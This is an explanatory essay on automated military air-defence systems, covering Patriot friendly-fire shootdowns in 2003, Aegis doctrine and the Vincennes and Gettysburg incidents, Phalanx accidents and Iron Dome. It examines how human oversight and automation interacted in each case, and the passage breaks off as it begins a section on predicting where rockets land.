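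If Hawley is right, the safeguard failed because nobody in this sequence had to approve a shot at this track. The standby setting kept the system from firing until someone gave an order, and the officer who gave it thought he was taking a step short of firing.

Accounts also differ on what the system was tracking. According to Central Command, operators mistook the aircraft for a missile. Hawley writes that investigators later attributed the track to electromagnetic interference between radars and that there was no object at its position. The battery had fired a PAC-3, which switches on its own seeker near the expected target. The seeker detected no ballistic missile there, but it detected White's aircraft nearby.

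Nobody has published the IFF result, and its relevance depends on which version is correct. If the missile label was on the aircraft's own track, a reply from White's transponder might have exposed the mistake. His father told UPI that White was flying close to his squadron commander, so two transponders would have had to fail. If the label was on a false track, working transponders would not have helped, because no aircraft was at that position to reply.

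Even without IFF, the crew could have checked the track by calling up its details on the console, which would have shown whether it was moving at the speed of a missile or of an aircraft. According to Riggs, the interceptors had launched before anyone looked. Soldiers also violated standard launch procedures, according to *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a news report on Central Command's findings, but the published summary did not specify which ones.

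Someone could still have aborted the intercept after the launch. The public record does not give the missiles' flight time, but UPI reports that White died six seconds after radioing that he had seen two missiles launched, so the crew had at least six seconds. An Army board of inquiry thought there had been enough evidence to stop the missiles in flight and recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley called this hindsight bias. He doubts that the crew knew they had hit an aircraft, and six seconds is very little time for a crew to stop believing that a missile is coming at them. In December 2004, a Central Command spokeswoman told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted.

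Events at another battery suggest how much the lack of time mattered. According to Riggs, a battery about 100 miles to the south saw the track of the other F/A-18 change from an unknown aircraft to a ballistic missile. It was ordered to launch, but its officers had more time because they were further from the apparent target. They examined the flight data and held fire. The next day, the battery that had killed White, as far as Riggs could establish, saw fifteen ballistic missiles on its display at once. It had lost contact with the battalion and had authority to shoot, but the crew held fire because they no longer trusted the system.

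### False tracks and Postol's hypothesis

False missile tracks had appeared before the invasion began. Riggs was at a battalion command post in Kuwait when operators saw a ballistic missile on their displays, and an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, ran in shouting at them not to shoot. Soldiers said they had nearly fired at a Navy F/A-18. Raytheon's trainer on site could not reproduce the false tracks, so crews could not practise recognising them. A battery in Jordan had experienced the same problem, but the units in Kuwait never received the information, according to an Army report quoted by Riggs.

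Theodore Postol, the MIT physicist who had disputed Patriot's record in 1991, proposed a physical cause. A radar measures distance by timing the echo of its own pulse. According to Postol, in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, an aircraft within range of two similar Patriot radars reflects pulses from both, and one radar may mistake the other's pulse for its own. If that second reflection arrives late by a time $\Delta t$, the radar shows an additional target, a ghost, further away than the aircraft by

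$$\Delta R = \frac{c\,\Delta t}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. The division by two reflects the radar's assumption that the pulse has travelled out and back. A delay of 0.1 milliseconds, the value in Postol's example, puts the ghost 15 km beyond the aircraft. It lies along the same line of sight, so it also appears higher. Postol calculated that at certain aircraft heights and distances between batteries, a ghost's altitude, speed and rate of descent would closely resemble those of a short-range Iraqi missile.

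Postol's hypothesis fits several facts. Many batteries were close together in Kuwait and southern Iraq, false tracks were common there, and a trainer working with one battery's equipment would have had trouble reproducing them. Hawley's mention of electromagnetic interference suggests a similar cause but does not confirm Postol's mechanism. If that mechanism was at work on 2 April, each radar could have been causing the other's error, so the two batteries' reports may not have been independent. The operators would then have been wrong to place so much confidence in the reports' agreement.

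But Postol called this explanation an informed guess. In April 2003 he had made a different one, suggesting to the Los Angeles Times that Patriot might be misreading IFF signals. Testing the new guess would require the radar data, and Riggs reports that none of the battalion's data recorders were working. The new guess also does not explain the Tornado shootdown, because the aircraft's actual flight path met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The error in that case was in the criteria, not the radar.

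### What the American inquiries blamed

The Defense Science Board found three shortfalls. Mode 4 had "performed very poorly", as it had in many earlier exercises, and the board said it was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and the airborne control aircraft did not reliably share or match their tracks, which could leave a battery "very much alone". The software, displays and training suited a heavy missile attack, but the war involved nine engagements of ballistic missiles and about 41,000 coalition flights.

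Tests had shown similar problems since the 1980s. UPI reports that in a 1988 exercise, Patriot batteries "fired" on half the friendly aircraft that strayed into their zones when the organisers jammed both radio and IFF. With IFF restored, the rate fell to 6%. A test in 1993 again produced unacceptable levels of simulated friendly fire. These results support the board's emphasis on IFF, but if the track in White's case was false, a reliable Mode 4 would have helped him less than the Tornado crew.

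Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, wanted to know how the Army had got into a position where such incidents were almost inevitable. Hawley and his colleagues at the Army Research Laboratory reviewed the inquiry files in 2004, interviewed people familiar with the system and watched crews train. They found that operational tests had repeatedly shown Patriot misclassifying tracks, and that developers had not fully corrected the problem or made sure crews knew about it. The developers had assumed that operators would catch the errors, but nobody had tested whether operators could. Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. The Army's board of inquiry thought Patriot "too lethal" for crews with such limited training.

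The earlier success against missiles had contributed to this. According to the briefing described by Government Executive, the officers at the consoles had trained mainly for ballistic missiles for twelve years, and their skill in following aircraft had "atrophied".

These explanations mostly fit together, because they deal with different points in the sequence. They differ over which repair would matter most. Better IFF and tighter criteria would have helped the Tornado, and fixing the interference or using semi-automatic mode might have saved White. The laboratory argues that the next error would take a different form, so the Army needed operators who could recognise an error they had never seen. I think this repair is the slowest and most expensive, and its success is the hardest to measure.

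### Two engagements in eleven

Vane asked for the laboratory's help because of the friendly-fire rate of American Patriot units in the war, which Hawley gives as 18%. The units carried out eleven engagements, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft.

The 18% figure counts decisions to engage, so it leaves out the near misses that Riggs describes and the F-16, which no Patriot fired at. The share is lower if missiles are counted instead. According to UPI, the head of the Missile Defense Agency told the Senate on 9 April that crews had launched 24. If one was fired at the Tornado and two at the F/A-18, about 12% were fired at friendly aircraft. Doubts about how many Iraqi missiles Patriot destroyed do not affect the 18%, because it includes every engagement, successful or not.

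The 18% rate also rests on only eleven cases. Treated as a random sample, two in eleven is compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about 2% to 52%. The rate also depends heavily on how many missiles the enemy fires. Had Iraq fired ninety missiles within Patriot's reach instead of nine, the same two errors would have produced a rate of about 2%. Measured against 41,000 flights, the two shootdowns amount to about one in 20,000. The 18% therefore describes Patriot's performance when there were many friendly aircraft and few enemy missiles, and it would be a poor forecast for a different war.

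### The reforms and their cost

The quickest reform limited Patriot units' authority to fire. The Air Force had operational control of the units, and Hawley writes that after the second shootdown it withdrew all their authority to engage, even in self-defence. A battery could then fire only with specific permission from the Air Force controller.

This protected pilots, but there was often too little time to obtain permission for a shot at a ballistic missile. Hawley judged that the decision effectively removed Patriot from combat. This harmed nobody in 2003, because no more ballistic missiles came. The rule also relied on the communications that had failed in the Tornado case, so a battery that had lost contact with its headquarters could not lawfully fire at a real missile aimed at its own radar. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

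The British Ministry of Defence said it was implementing its board's recommendations and three from the head of RAF Strike Command: an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off, a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure, and a review of doctrine to improve liaison and airspace co-ordination. None of these three measures reduces a battery's ability to fire.

The Army prepared a large Patriot software update, called PDB-6, to correct the faults exposed in the war. As part of the same programme, it tried out a Fire Coordination Center at the battalion's command post, which Hawley compares to the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser. A larger team with more information was meant to make the firing decision instead of two people in a van, provided that it could decide fast enough.

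Soldiers in the trial completed their training events without reaching the required performance. In the test itself, friendly fire and the conditions that lead to it remained "all-too-frequent". Army evaluators concluded that the new software required more of operators than the Army's training standard prepared them for. According to Hawley, these problems were still mostly ignored in the request to release the software. The test crew's weak preparation may partly explain the poor results, so it is hard to judge the new centre itself.

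The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control and training them on confusing scenarios. It also expected a successor system, MEADS, to replace Patriot by around 2015. That did not happen, so the fixes to Patriot mattered for longer than the board had planned.

By 2017 Hawley saw some progress. The Army accepted that the system was not always right, had added oversight to the decisions leading to a launch, and used incidents like those of 2003 to teach crews to question the computer's labels. But it had not made the training much longer, and it had added most of the new material to old courses. Soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. Tests of later software still produced incidents like those of 2003, especially when events did not follow the script. He concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic,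 whichever mode it is set to.

### Bahrain and Kuwait, March 2026

Two events in the war with Iran revived these questions, though neither has yet produced evidence about Patriot's modes.

Before dawn on 9 March 2026, an explosion over the Mahazza neighbourhood on the Bahraini island of Sitra damaged about 60 homes and injured 32 people, including children. Bahrain and US Central Command blamed an Iranian drone. Later, in response to questions from Reuters, a Bahraini government spokesperson acknowledged that a Patriot missile had been involved, but said it had intercepted a drone in mid-air and saved lives. The government would not say whether Bahraini or American forces had fired the missile.

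Lewis, Duitsman and Lair (2026), in *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, used videos and satellite images to reach a different conclusion. A video shows an interceptor leaving a site near Riffa, about 7 km from the damaged homes, on a much lower path than the previous interceptor. It dips behind a building at a height of roughly 240 metres, and a flash follows 1.3 seconds later. They have moderate-to-high confidence that an American-operated interceptor passed over the neighbourhood, and they think its explosion caused most of the damage. They attribute the battery to US forces mainly because it has been there since at least 2009, long before Bahrain had its own Patriots.

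They consider a drone less likely because of the pattern of damage and the absence of drone debris, but they do not rule one out and could not establish why the missile exploded. Three outside experts consulted by Reuters found no reason to dispute the analysis, and neither Bahrain nor the United States had produced evidence of a drone. The case that an interceptor did much of the damage is therefore strong.

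Nobody has said publicly whether the battery was in semi-automatic or automatic mode. An operator might have approved the shot after misjudging the danger to the homes below, the computer might have fired by itself, or the missile might have malfunctioned after a sound decision to fire. In any case, there was little time to abort. A video that includes the launch shows the flash about eight seconds in, so the missile flew for no longer than that.

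The other event took place in Kuwait, where friendly fire brought down three American F-15E fighters. Early reports named a Patriot battery as the suspected cause, and later ones a Kuwaiti fighter. CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026) cites unnamed sources for "Kuwaiti friendly fire", which could mean either. If a fighter pilot fired, the losses were a case of mistaken identity between aircraft and are not evidence about missile interception systems. They should not count as a third Patriot shootdown until an official inquiry identifies the weapon.

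## Missile defence on warships with Aegis and Phalanx

Aegis is the battle management system of the US Navy's cruisers and destroyers, and it connects a large radar to the ship's missiles and guns. The Navy first fielded it in 1983 and has since put it on more than 80 ships, according to *Army of None* by Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who later worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon. Aegis crews write many of the system's rules themselves, whereas Patriot crews in 2003 chose among a handful of modes whose rules engineers had written years earlier.

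Scharre visited the centre in Dahlgren, Virginia, where the Navy trains its Aegis crews, to find out whether their methods could be a model for using autonomous weapons safely. He was impressed. His book was published in 2018, six years before an Aegis cruiser shot down an American fighter and narrowly missed a second.

### Doctrine statements

The crew direct combat from consoles in the ship's combat information center. A computer called Command and Decision controls the radar and weapons according to if-then rules, which the Navy calls doctrine statements. Each statement describes a type of track and specifies what the system may do against it without human input.

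Aegis has four settings for engaging targets. In *Manual*, a person must order each engagement. In *Semi-Auto*, the computer works out a firing solution (which weapon to use and how to aim it) and a person decides whether to fire. *Auto SM* automates more of the preparation, but a person must still take a positive action before a missile leaves the ship. *Auto-Special* is the only setting in which the system fires by itself at any track that fits the statement, unless somebody stops it. The names are a little misleading, because two of the three settings with "auto" in the name still need a person's decision to fire.

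A captain can use several settings at once. One statement might apply Auto SM to aircraft while another applies Auto-Special to cruise missiles, which give less warning. Crews can activate statements one at a time or in packages.

Captain Pete Galluch, who ran the training centre when Scharre visited, described how a ship prepares its doctrine statements. Months before a deployment, a board of the ship's officers and senior enlisted sailors studies the mission, the region and the intelligence, and recommends a set of statements to the captain. A destroyer bound for the western Pacific may therefore carry different rules from one bound for the Persian Gulf. The board sorts the statements into non-saturation doctrine, for when the crew can examine each threat, and saturation doctrine, for a raid large enough to overwhelm the crew. Galluch grouped his saturation statements so that one button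 activated them all.

Only the captain may activate weapons doctrine. The captain can delegate that right to the tactical action officer, who runs the fight from the combat information center, but must do so in writing. Galluch had eighteen years of experience and had served on three Aegis ships before he took command of one. Scharre contrasts this with the first Patriot shootdown of 2003, when a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training had to make the decision.

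Galluch said he was comfortable spending months in the Gulf with no doctrine active, because a crew can fire a missile by hand in seconds. He saw a need for the automatic settings because a watch has just ten or twelve people. They can deal with one or two missiles by hand, but if they are also controlling fighters, launching a helicopter and fighting off patrol boats while cruise missiles arrive from several directions, they will miss something.

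In The War Zone's *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy’s Ever-Evolving Aegis*, Rich Calabrese, a director at Lockheed Martin, which develops Aegis, said that the system could in theory have run without people from the first day, and that how far it does so depends on how much crews trust it. He said engagements now happen so fast that "there's really no time for the operator to be in the loop". He expects operators to command by negation, meaning the system acts unless someone forbids it, and he said newer software shows them the reasons or probabilities behind its choices so they can judge when to object.

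Calabrese works for the company that sells the automation, but the short time available supports his view when a fast missile appears over the horizon seconds before impact. Galluch would not dispute that. They disagree about all less extreme cases, which include both of the shootdowns described below. In each, the crew was dealing with one or two aircraft, few enough that Galluch would have wanted people to decide.

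### One rule and three tracks

The Navy keeps its doctrine statements secret, so the example below and its numbers are invented. Distances are in nautical miles (1.85 km each) and speeds are in knots (nautical miles per hour).

*If a track lies on a bearing between 060 and 120 degrees, is within 15 miles of the ship, flies below 3,000 feet at more than 250 knots, and has given no friendly or civilian IFF reply, engage it under Auto-Special.*

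| | Anti-ship missile | Airliner | Fighter returning to its carrier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Bearing** (060 to 120) | 085 | 100 | 110 |
| **Range** (under 15 miles) | 12 miles | 14 miles | 10 miles |
| **Height** (under 3,000 feet) | 30 feet | 31,000 feet | 2,000 feet |
| **Speed** (over 250 knots) | 560 knots | 460 knots | 300 knots |
| **IFF reply** (none) | None | Civilian | None received |
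| **Result** | System fires | No action | System fires |

The airliner fails two of the five conditions, so the system would not fire at it even if its transponder broke. The fighter has descended to land, and either its transponder or the ship's receiver has failed. It meets all five conditions, as the missile does, so the system fires at it.

The crew could fix the rule in several ways, each with a drawback. Raising the minimum speed to 400 knots would spare this fighter but not one returning faster than that, and the system would no longer fire automatically at slower missiles. Excluding the bearings along which aircraft approach the carrier would protect the pilots, but an enemy who noticed the gap could send missiles through it. The crew could also put that sector under Auto SM, so that the system would prepare the shot at the fighter and wait for a person to decide. That person would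 have to know something the five conditions leave out, such as that a jet was due to land.

### The fire inhibit switch

Doctrine statements cannot launch a missile while the fire inhibit switch is off. The switch needs a key. When a sailor inserts the key, a red light comes on. Turning the key to the right changes the light to green and makes the weapons live. While the light is red or the key is removed, the hardware prevents a launch, so a software error cannot cause one. Galluch said no voltage can then reach the rocket to ignite it.

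Crews use the switch to test their rules. After arriving in a new region, they activate their doctrine with the light red and watch whether any ordinary traffic would make the system fire. This is sensible, but it reveals only the errors that the traffic happens to trigger. A crew testing the invented rule above might watch fighters land for a week without seeing a problem, because every fighter answered the IFF query, and the error would appear only when an IFF set failed.

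The switch also resembles the launcher standby that US commanders imposed on Patriot in 2003, and it could fail in a similar way. The way the parts work suggests that if a crew left an Auto-Special statement active after a test, turning the key to green would permit the system to fire at the first track that matched the statement. Aegis crews have a safeguard that the Patriot battalion lacked, because the captain who activates the doctrine is on the same ship as the key and should know what turning it will allow.

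### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

Galluch told Scharre that "Aegis today is not the Aegis of *Vincennes*". He was referring to the morning of 3 July 1988, when the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down an Iran Air Airbus and killed all 290 people on board. The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield in Iran, on a scheduled flight to Dubai. About seven minutes after takeoff, *Vincennes* fired two Standard missiles at it, the main air defence missile of Aegis ships.

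Aegis recorded its data on tape, so investigators could compare the system's measurements with what the crew had told one another. The U.S. Department of Defense published the Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, as *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988). The table uses two accounts of the inquiry's findings, the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* and the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*.

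| | Recorded data | What the crew reported or believed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **IFF** | Mode III reply, code 6760, throughout | A Mode II reply associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| **Height** | Climbing steadily | Descending towards the ship |
| **Speed** | Slow, and gradually increasing | That of a fighter jet |
| **Course** | Steady, inside a civilian air corridor | A possible attack |

The IFF error came first. Civilian and military aircraft both reply in Mode III, but only military aircraft reply in Mode II. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* explains that an operator wrongly matched a Mode II signal from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas to the airliner taking off. Aegis also picked up the airliner's Mode III reply. The officer coordinating air defence knew that Iranian military aircraft used both modes, so the Mode III reply did not make him doubt the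 Mode II one.

He looked for other evidence by having a sailor check the published flight schedule. The sailor reported that no flight was due, but the room was dark, Dubai and Bandar Abbas were in different time zones, and the flight was late. Captain Will Rogers, who was busy with the gunboats, then received a report that an Iranian F-14 had taken off.

The belief that the aircraft was descending is harder to explain, because the recorded heights rose the whole way. Aegis identifies each track by a number. *The Vicennes incident*, a paper from the Naval Postgraduate School, examines whether the numbers of Flight 655 and another aircraft in the area were swapped, either in the crew's minds or on their consoles. Someone who asked about the old number would then have received correct data about the wrong aircraft. This would explain the reports of descent but not the IFF error, which had a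 separate cause. Fogarty put more weight on the crew's state of mind, and thought stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major part.

There is good evidence that people could have read the situation correctly. The frigate USS *Sides* tracked the same aircraft and recorded the same Mode III reply. According to the Iran Chamber Society, its crew identified the aircraft as non-hostile and turned to other things only seconds before *Vincennes* fired. *Sides* was not in a gun battle, which probably helped its crew identify the aircraft correctly.

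Rogers ordered the launch on the basis of reports from other people. When the findings leaked in August 1988, Time summarised them in the headline *Blaming Men Not Machines*. The headline separates human error from machine error a little too sharply, because the display made one of the most important facts about the track, whether the aircraft was rising or falling, easy to get wrong. The consoles gave the correct height but only as a number, so an operator had to remember the previous reading and compare the two.

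The recorded data partly support Work's suggestion that more automation might have prevented the shootdown. They show a climbing aircraft with a civilian IFF reply, which the invented rule above would have ignored on both height and IFF. But a rule that treated any Mode II reply as hostile would have done no better than the crew if it had received the same wrong match. Automation would have removed the errors people made in passing on numbers, but not the error of linking a radio signal to the wrong aircraft.

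### USS Gettysburg

On 21 December 2024, the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* launched its first strike of the deployment against the Houthis in Yemen. The Houthis answered with drones and cruise missiles, and the carrier's group defended itself for several hours. The cruiser USS *Gettysburg* was in charge of the group's air and missile defence. At about 2:25 a.m. Red Sea time on 22 December, it began firing at American jets coming in to land.

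The Navy published its investigation in December 2025, with heavy redactions. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists three contributing causes: too little joint training of the cruiser and the group, too little "forceful backup" (crew members challenging mistakes) on the cruiser, and a lack of cohesion across the group. The summary does not mention faulty equipment, which the full report covers at length.

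*Gettysburg* had three electronic ways to recognise an American aircraft, all of them unreliable. The first was IFF. *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026), a reconstruction by an Indian Air Force officer, cites the watch officer's logbook, which shows that the secure IFF mode failed an average of eleven times a day in the week before the shootdown. In the last five hours it failed and was reset five more times, about twice the previous week's rate. The crew did not report the failures to the carrier's staff, although standing orders required working IFF on every American ship.

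The second was Link 16, a radio network through which ships and aircraft share tracks and friendly aircraft report their positions. It had been dropping out for weeks. That night it failed at about 6 p.m. and came back just after 9 p.m., according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). It was therefore nominally working again when the cruiser fired, but the investigation lists a problem with the aircraft's position reports among the ship's deficiencies. The third was the Cooperative Engagement Capability, which combines radar measurements from several ships and aircraft into shared tracks. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes sailors who said that IFF replies were sometimes out of date, missing from the display or not matched to those tracks.

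The people on watch did not know that IFF was down. Air Force Times quotes the investigators on the crew's "expectation and false belief" that both IFF and Link 16 were working, so the missing reply looked like evidence of an enemy. If the crew had known about the fault, they could have inferred almost nothing from a missing reply, because every friendly aircraft would also have appeared not to reply.

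Radar coverage was also poor. The cruiser had reduced its own coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the engagements. The radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar too. An aircraft that first appears on the display already close and descending looks rather like a missile that has just come over the horizon. This may have helped to mislead the crew, though that is a guess.

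People who knew the flight plan might have made up for the missing data. The crew of *Gettysburg* had only a couple of printed slides from the strike briefing, and Shukla reports that these left out the plan for the defending fighters. The cruiser had rejoined the carrier three days earlier, after spending only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. When the carrier reassigned some of the strike jets to defence, the cruiser's commanding officer, Captain Justin Hodges, was surprised enough to call his superiors about it. Later, observers on his ship believed that every friendly aircraft had landed, but fighters, tankers and the radar aircraft were still flying.

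### A minute to decide, and five to react

According to Shukla, *Gettysburg* detected two incoming tracks at 11:23 p.m. and announced at 11:24 that it was engaging the first. The officer responsible for air defence, the tactical action officer and Hodges all took part in the decision. They fired an SM-2, a version of the Standard missile, citing self-defence. Air Force Times puts the shots about a minute later.

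Air Force Times reports that the crew tagged both aircraft as "unknown" instead of "friendly", while The War Zone reports that the ship had identified the first jet as a Houthi cruise missile. The crew may have switched from one label to the other, since Air Force Times also mentions a false identification as an anti-ship missile. Even weapons *hold* permits self-defence, so a crew that believes a missile is coming at its own ship can fire despite the status meant to protect unidentified aircraft.

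The first jet's speed should have raised doubt that it was a cruise missile. The jet, an F/A-18F that had been refuelling other aircraft, was passing through 2,000 feet at about 300 knots. A cruise missile flying just below the speed of sound is nearly twice as fast. The jet had also checked in with the carrier's approach controllers, so people a few miles away knew who it was.

The crew of the first F/A-18F saw the launch and assumed that the ship was shooting at a drone. They realised the missile was aimed at them when it changed course, and ejected just before it reached the jet. Rescuers recovered both crew members. About 40 seconds after the first launch, *Gettysburg* fired again, at a second F/A-18F five miles behind. That jet's crew had seen the first explosion and knew the second missile was aimed at them. The pilot lit the afterburners and both crew members considered ejecting, but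 they waited when they saw the missile's motor burn out. The missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them, shook the jet and fell into the sea. Shukla credits the pilot's manoeuvring for the miss.

Other aircraft were also in danger. The cruiser targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it. The ship's helicopter was approaching the deck, and nobody had told its crew about the engagement. The flash of the first launch overloaded their night-vision goggles, and the ship fired the second missile while the helicopter was still close by.

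The carrier's staff could stop the cruiser because the group operated under command by negation, the principle that Calabrese recommends for operators and machines. The superior on the carrier was on the loop, much as an operator is in Auto-Special, so he had to notice the mistake in time. The first sign of it on the carrier came at 11:25, when the group's military lawyer saw friendly symbols where the display had shown a missile. Then somebody said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." According to the investigators, the officer on watch gave no order to stop for almost five minutes. The War Zone adds that people did call for a ceasefire, but they were ignored or not heard.

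Even a perfect reaction to the first launch might have come too late for the first jet. The second jet had about 40 seconds, enough time for one clear order over a working radio, but it survived only through luck or good flying.

### People fired, with a mistaken picture

The *Gettysburg* investigation treats the shot as Hodges's decision throughout, so Aegis did not fire by itself under Auto-Special. The report calls the decision wrong "when measured against the totality of information available". It also finds that he had lost situational awareness and that his team was unable to help him regain it. People at several levels could have prevented the engagement, according to the report. The Navy relieved him in January 2025.

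He based his decision partly on the picture the equipment gave him. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* reports that investigators also faulted the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. A Navy officer told The War Zone that the software fault affecting IFF was "across the board" and not limited to cruisers. The Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting this and other deficiencies in Aegis since the incident. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the group.

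The errors in the two shootdowns occurred at different points. People garbled correct data on *Vincennes*, while those on *Gettysburg* believed data that were incomplete or wrong. More automatic firing would have had opposite effects in the two cases. The Navy jet, at 2,000 feet and 300 knots with no IFF reply, has the same values as the third track in the invented example. If it had also been in the right sector, the invented rule would have led the system to fire at the jet but not at the airliner.

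The *Gettysburg* case also fits poorly with Scharre's favourable picture of Aegis. He attributes its safety to experienced captains, their personal control of the rules, and Galluch's aim that "there is a conscious decision to fire a weapon". All of these appear to have been in place on *Gettysburg*. A senior captain made a conscious but mistaken decision, with two other officers involved.

Scharre is more convincing when he contrasts the theory that accidents are inevitable in complex, fast-reacting systems with the record of a few organisations that rarely have them. One of his examples is the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which began after the loss of the submarine *Thresher* in 1963. Inspectors check every critical component, and somebody must correct any fault, or a responsible authority must approve it, before the submarine proceeds. By 2003 the Navy had lost no submarines certified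 under the programme. On *Gettysburg*, sailors logged eleven IFF failures a day and the ship continued to command the group's air defence. If IFF faults had required the same kind of approval, somebody above the ship would at least have known that its crew could not tell friends from enemies. However, the programme deals with leaks and valves, and a warship under attack cannot return to port whenever a receiver fails.

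### Ships without Aegis

American aircraft carriers and amphibious ships have a smaller system, the Ship Self-Defense System, which protects only the ship it is on. It combines tracks from several radars and other sensors and connects them to short-range missiles, decoys and guns. One of those missiles is a successor to the Sea Sparrow. In 1992, the carrier *Saratoga* fired two Sea Sparrows at a Turkish destroyer by mistake.

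The Ship Self-Defense System also works from doctrine that the crew sets, which can range from only recommending when to engage and with which weapon to responding to a missile automatically. The case for automatic response is stronger here than for a cruiser defending a whole group, because a track within range of a short-range missile has already passed the outer defences and leaves little time to act. The short range also limits the damage from a mistake, since the ship can hit only what comes near it, although on a carrier that includes its own aircraft every time they land.

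### Phalanx, the last layer

Phalanx is a ship's last defence against missiles that get past its other defences. It is a six-barrelled 20 mm gun with its own search and tracking radars, mounted under a white dome. It fires up to 75 rounds a second and has an effective range of roughly 1.5 km. The tracking radar follows both the target and the outgoing rounds, and the computer corrects the aim until the rounds meet the target. The US Navy has used Phalanx since about 1980, and in January 2024 the destroyer *Gravely* used one to shoot down a Houthi cruise missile about a mile from the ship.

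Once a sailor has enabled its automatic mode, Phalanx searches for, selects, tracks and fires at targets without further orders. It selects objects that are approaching at a speed within set limits, on a course that could hit the ship. It does not use identification friend or foe (IFF), so it would treat a friendly jet that met these criteria the same way as a missile. According to ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, automatic mode is usually enabled because more missiles are coming in than people can handle.

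Crews can also choose a manual setting, in which the gun does everything up to firing but shoots only when somebody presses a button. In automatic mode, the crew can use a hold-fire control to stop the gun from shooting. A missile at 300 m/s crosses the last 1.5 km in five seconds, so a sailor who waits to see which target the gun has selected will usually be too late to use the control. It is more useful beforehand, for example when the crew knows that a helicopter is about to land.

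*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American technology policy group ARI, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are "largely fixed" once a military has fielded a system, and that the time to examine them is before the contract. This describes Phalanx well, since its crew can do little beyond enabling it, adjusting its limits and holding its fire. It fits Aegis less well, because the crew rewrites the doctrine before each deployment and so can still change some important conditions after delivery. ARI's point does apply to *Gettysburg*'s IFF fault, which lay in software that the crew could not rewrite.

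### Three accidents with Phalanx

The first serious accident happened during an exercise off the American east coast in October 1989. A Phalanx on the USS *El Paso* hit a target drone, then fired again at the wreckage as it fell towards the sea. Some of the rounds struck the bridge of the USS *Iwo Jima* and killed an officer. People had approved the exercise, but the gun fired the second burst automatically. The falling drone still met its criteria for an approaching object, and the system had no information about the ship behind the drone.

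On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraq fired Silkworm anti-ship missiles at a group of coalition ships off Kuwait. The battleship USS *Missouri* launched chaff, a cloud of metallised strips that gives radar a false target. By the usual account, the frigate USS *Jarrett*, two or three miles away, had its Phalanx in automatic mode, and the gun locked on to the chaff and fired. Four rounds hit *Missouri* but caused no serious injuries. The British destroyer *Gloucester* shot down the one missile that threatened the ships.

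In this case the gun fired automatically, and nobody had made an obvious mistake. *Missouri*'s crew was right to launch chaff, and *Jarrett*'s crew had good reason to enable its gun with a missile in the air. The accident happened because two defences, each working as designed, happened to be close together. To prevent it with the hold-fire control, a sailor on *Jarrett* would have had to foresee that another ship's chaff would look like a target.

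The third accident is the hardest to attribute to either human or machine error. In June 1996, an American A-6 Intruder was towing a target for the Japanese destroyer *Yugiri* during an exercise west of Hawaii. The destroyer's Phalanx locked on to the aircraft instead of the target and shot the plane down. Both airmen ejected and survived. The investigation found that the officer in charge of the gun had given the order to fire before the aircraft was out of range. The order would have been harmless if the gun had locked on to the intended target.

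### Phalanx on land

From 2005, the US Army mounted Phalanx guns on trailers to protect its bases in Iraq from rockets and mortar shells. This land version was part of a system called C-RAM (counter-rocket, artillery and mortar). Its rounds could fall on people living nearby, so the Army switched to shells that destroy themselves in the air if they miss. Because many friendly helicopters and drones flew in the area, the Army also required a soldier to check that none was in the way and approve before the gun fired. The system detects and tracks the incoming round and aims the gun itself.

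A soldier on land has more time to approve firing than a sailor would have at sea. A mortar shell can be in the air for twenty seconds or more, and radars elsewhere on the base can detect it soon after launch, so the soldier has time for one quick check. The check is also narrower than the decision on *Gettysburg*, because the radar has already identified the object as a shell from its arc and the soldier only has to look for aircraft near the line of fire. If he is late, the shell lands on the base. A sailor making the same check with the ship's gun would have to finish it within about five seconds, and a hit from an anti-ship missile could destroy the ship.

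## Iron Dome and the choice of which rockets to intercept

Iron Dome, Israel's defence against short-range rockets, covers towns and cities, whereas a land-based Phalanx protects a single base. Most of the rockets Iron Dome faces are unguided, and many would land in fields if left alone, so crews fire interceptors only at those likely to hit something that people have marked for protection.

An Iron Dome battery would soon run out of interceptors if it fired at every rocket. According to CSIS's *Iron Dome (Israel)*, a battery has a radar, a battle management system and three or four launchers with up to 20 Tamir interceptors each, so it can fire at most 80 before reloading. CEPA's *Iron Dome Shows AI's Risks and Rewards* reports that militants in Gaza launched as many as 130 rockets in a single attack in May 2021. The Jerusalem Post's *From first intercept to 10,000 combat intercepts* (2026)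 puts the success rate since 2011 above 90%, which presumably covers only the rockets that crews tried to stop.

### Predicting where a rocket will land

Ignoring air resistance, a rocket that finishes its burn near the ground at speed $v$ and angle $\theta$ lands at a distance of

$$R = \frac{v^2 \sin 2\theta}{g}$$

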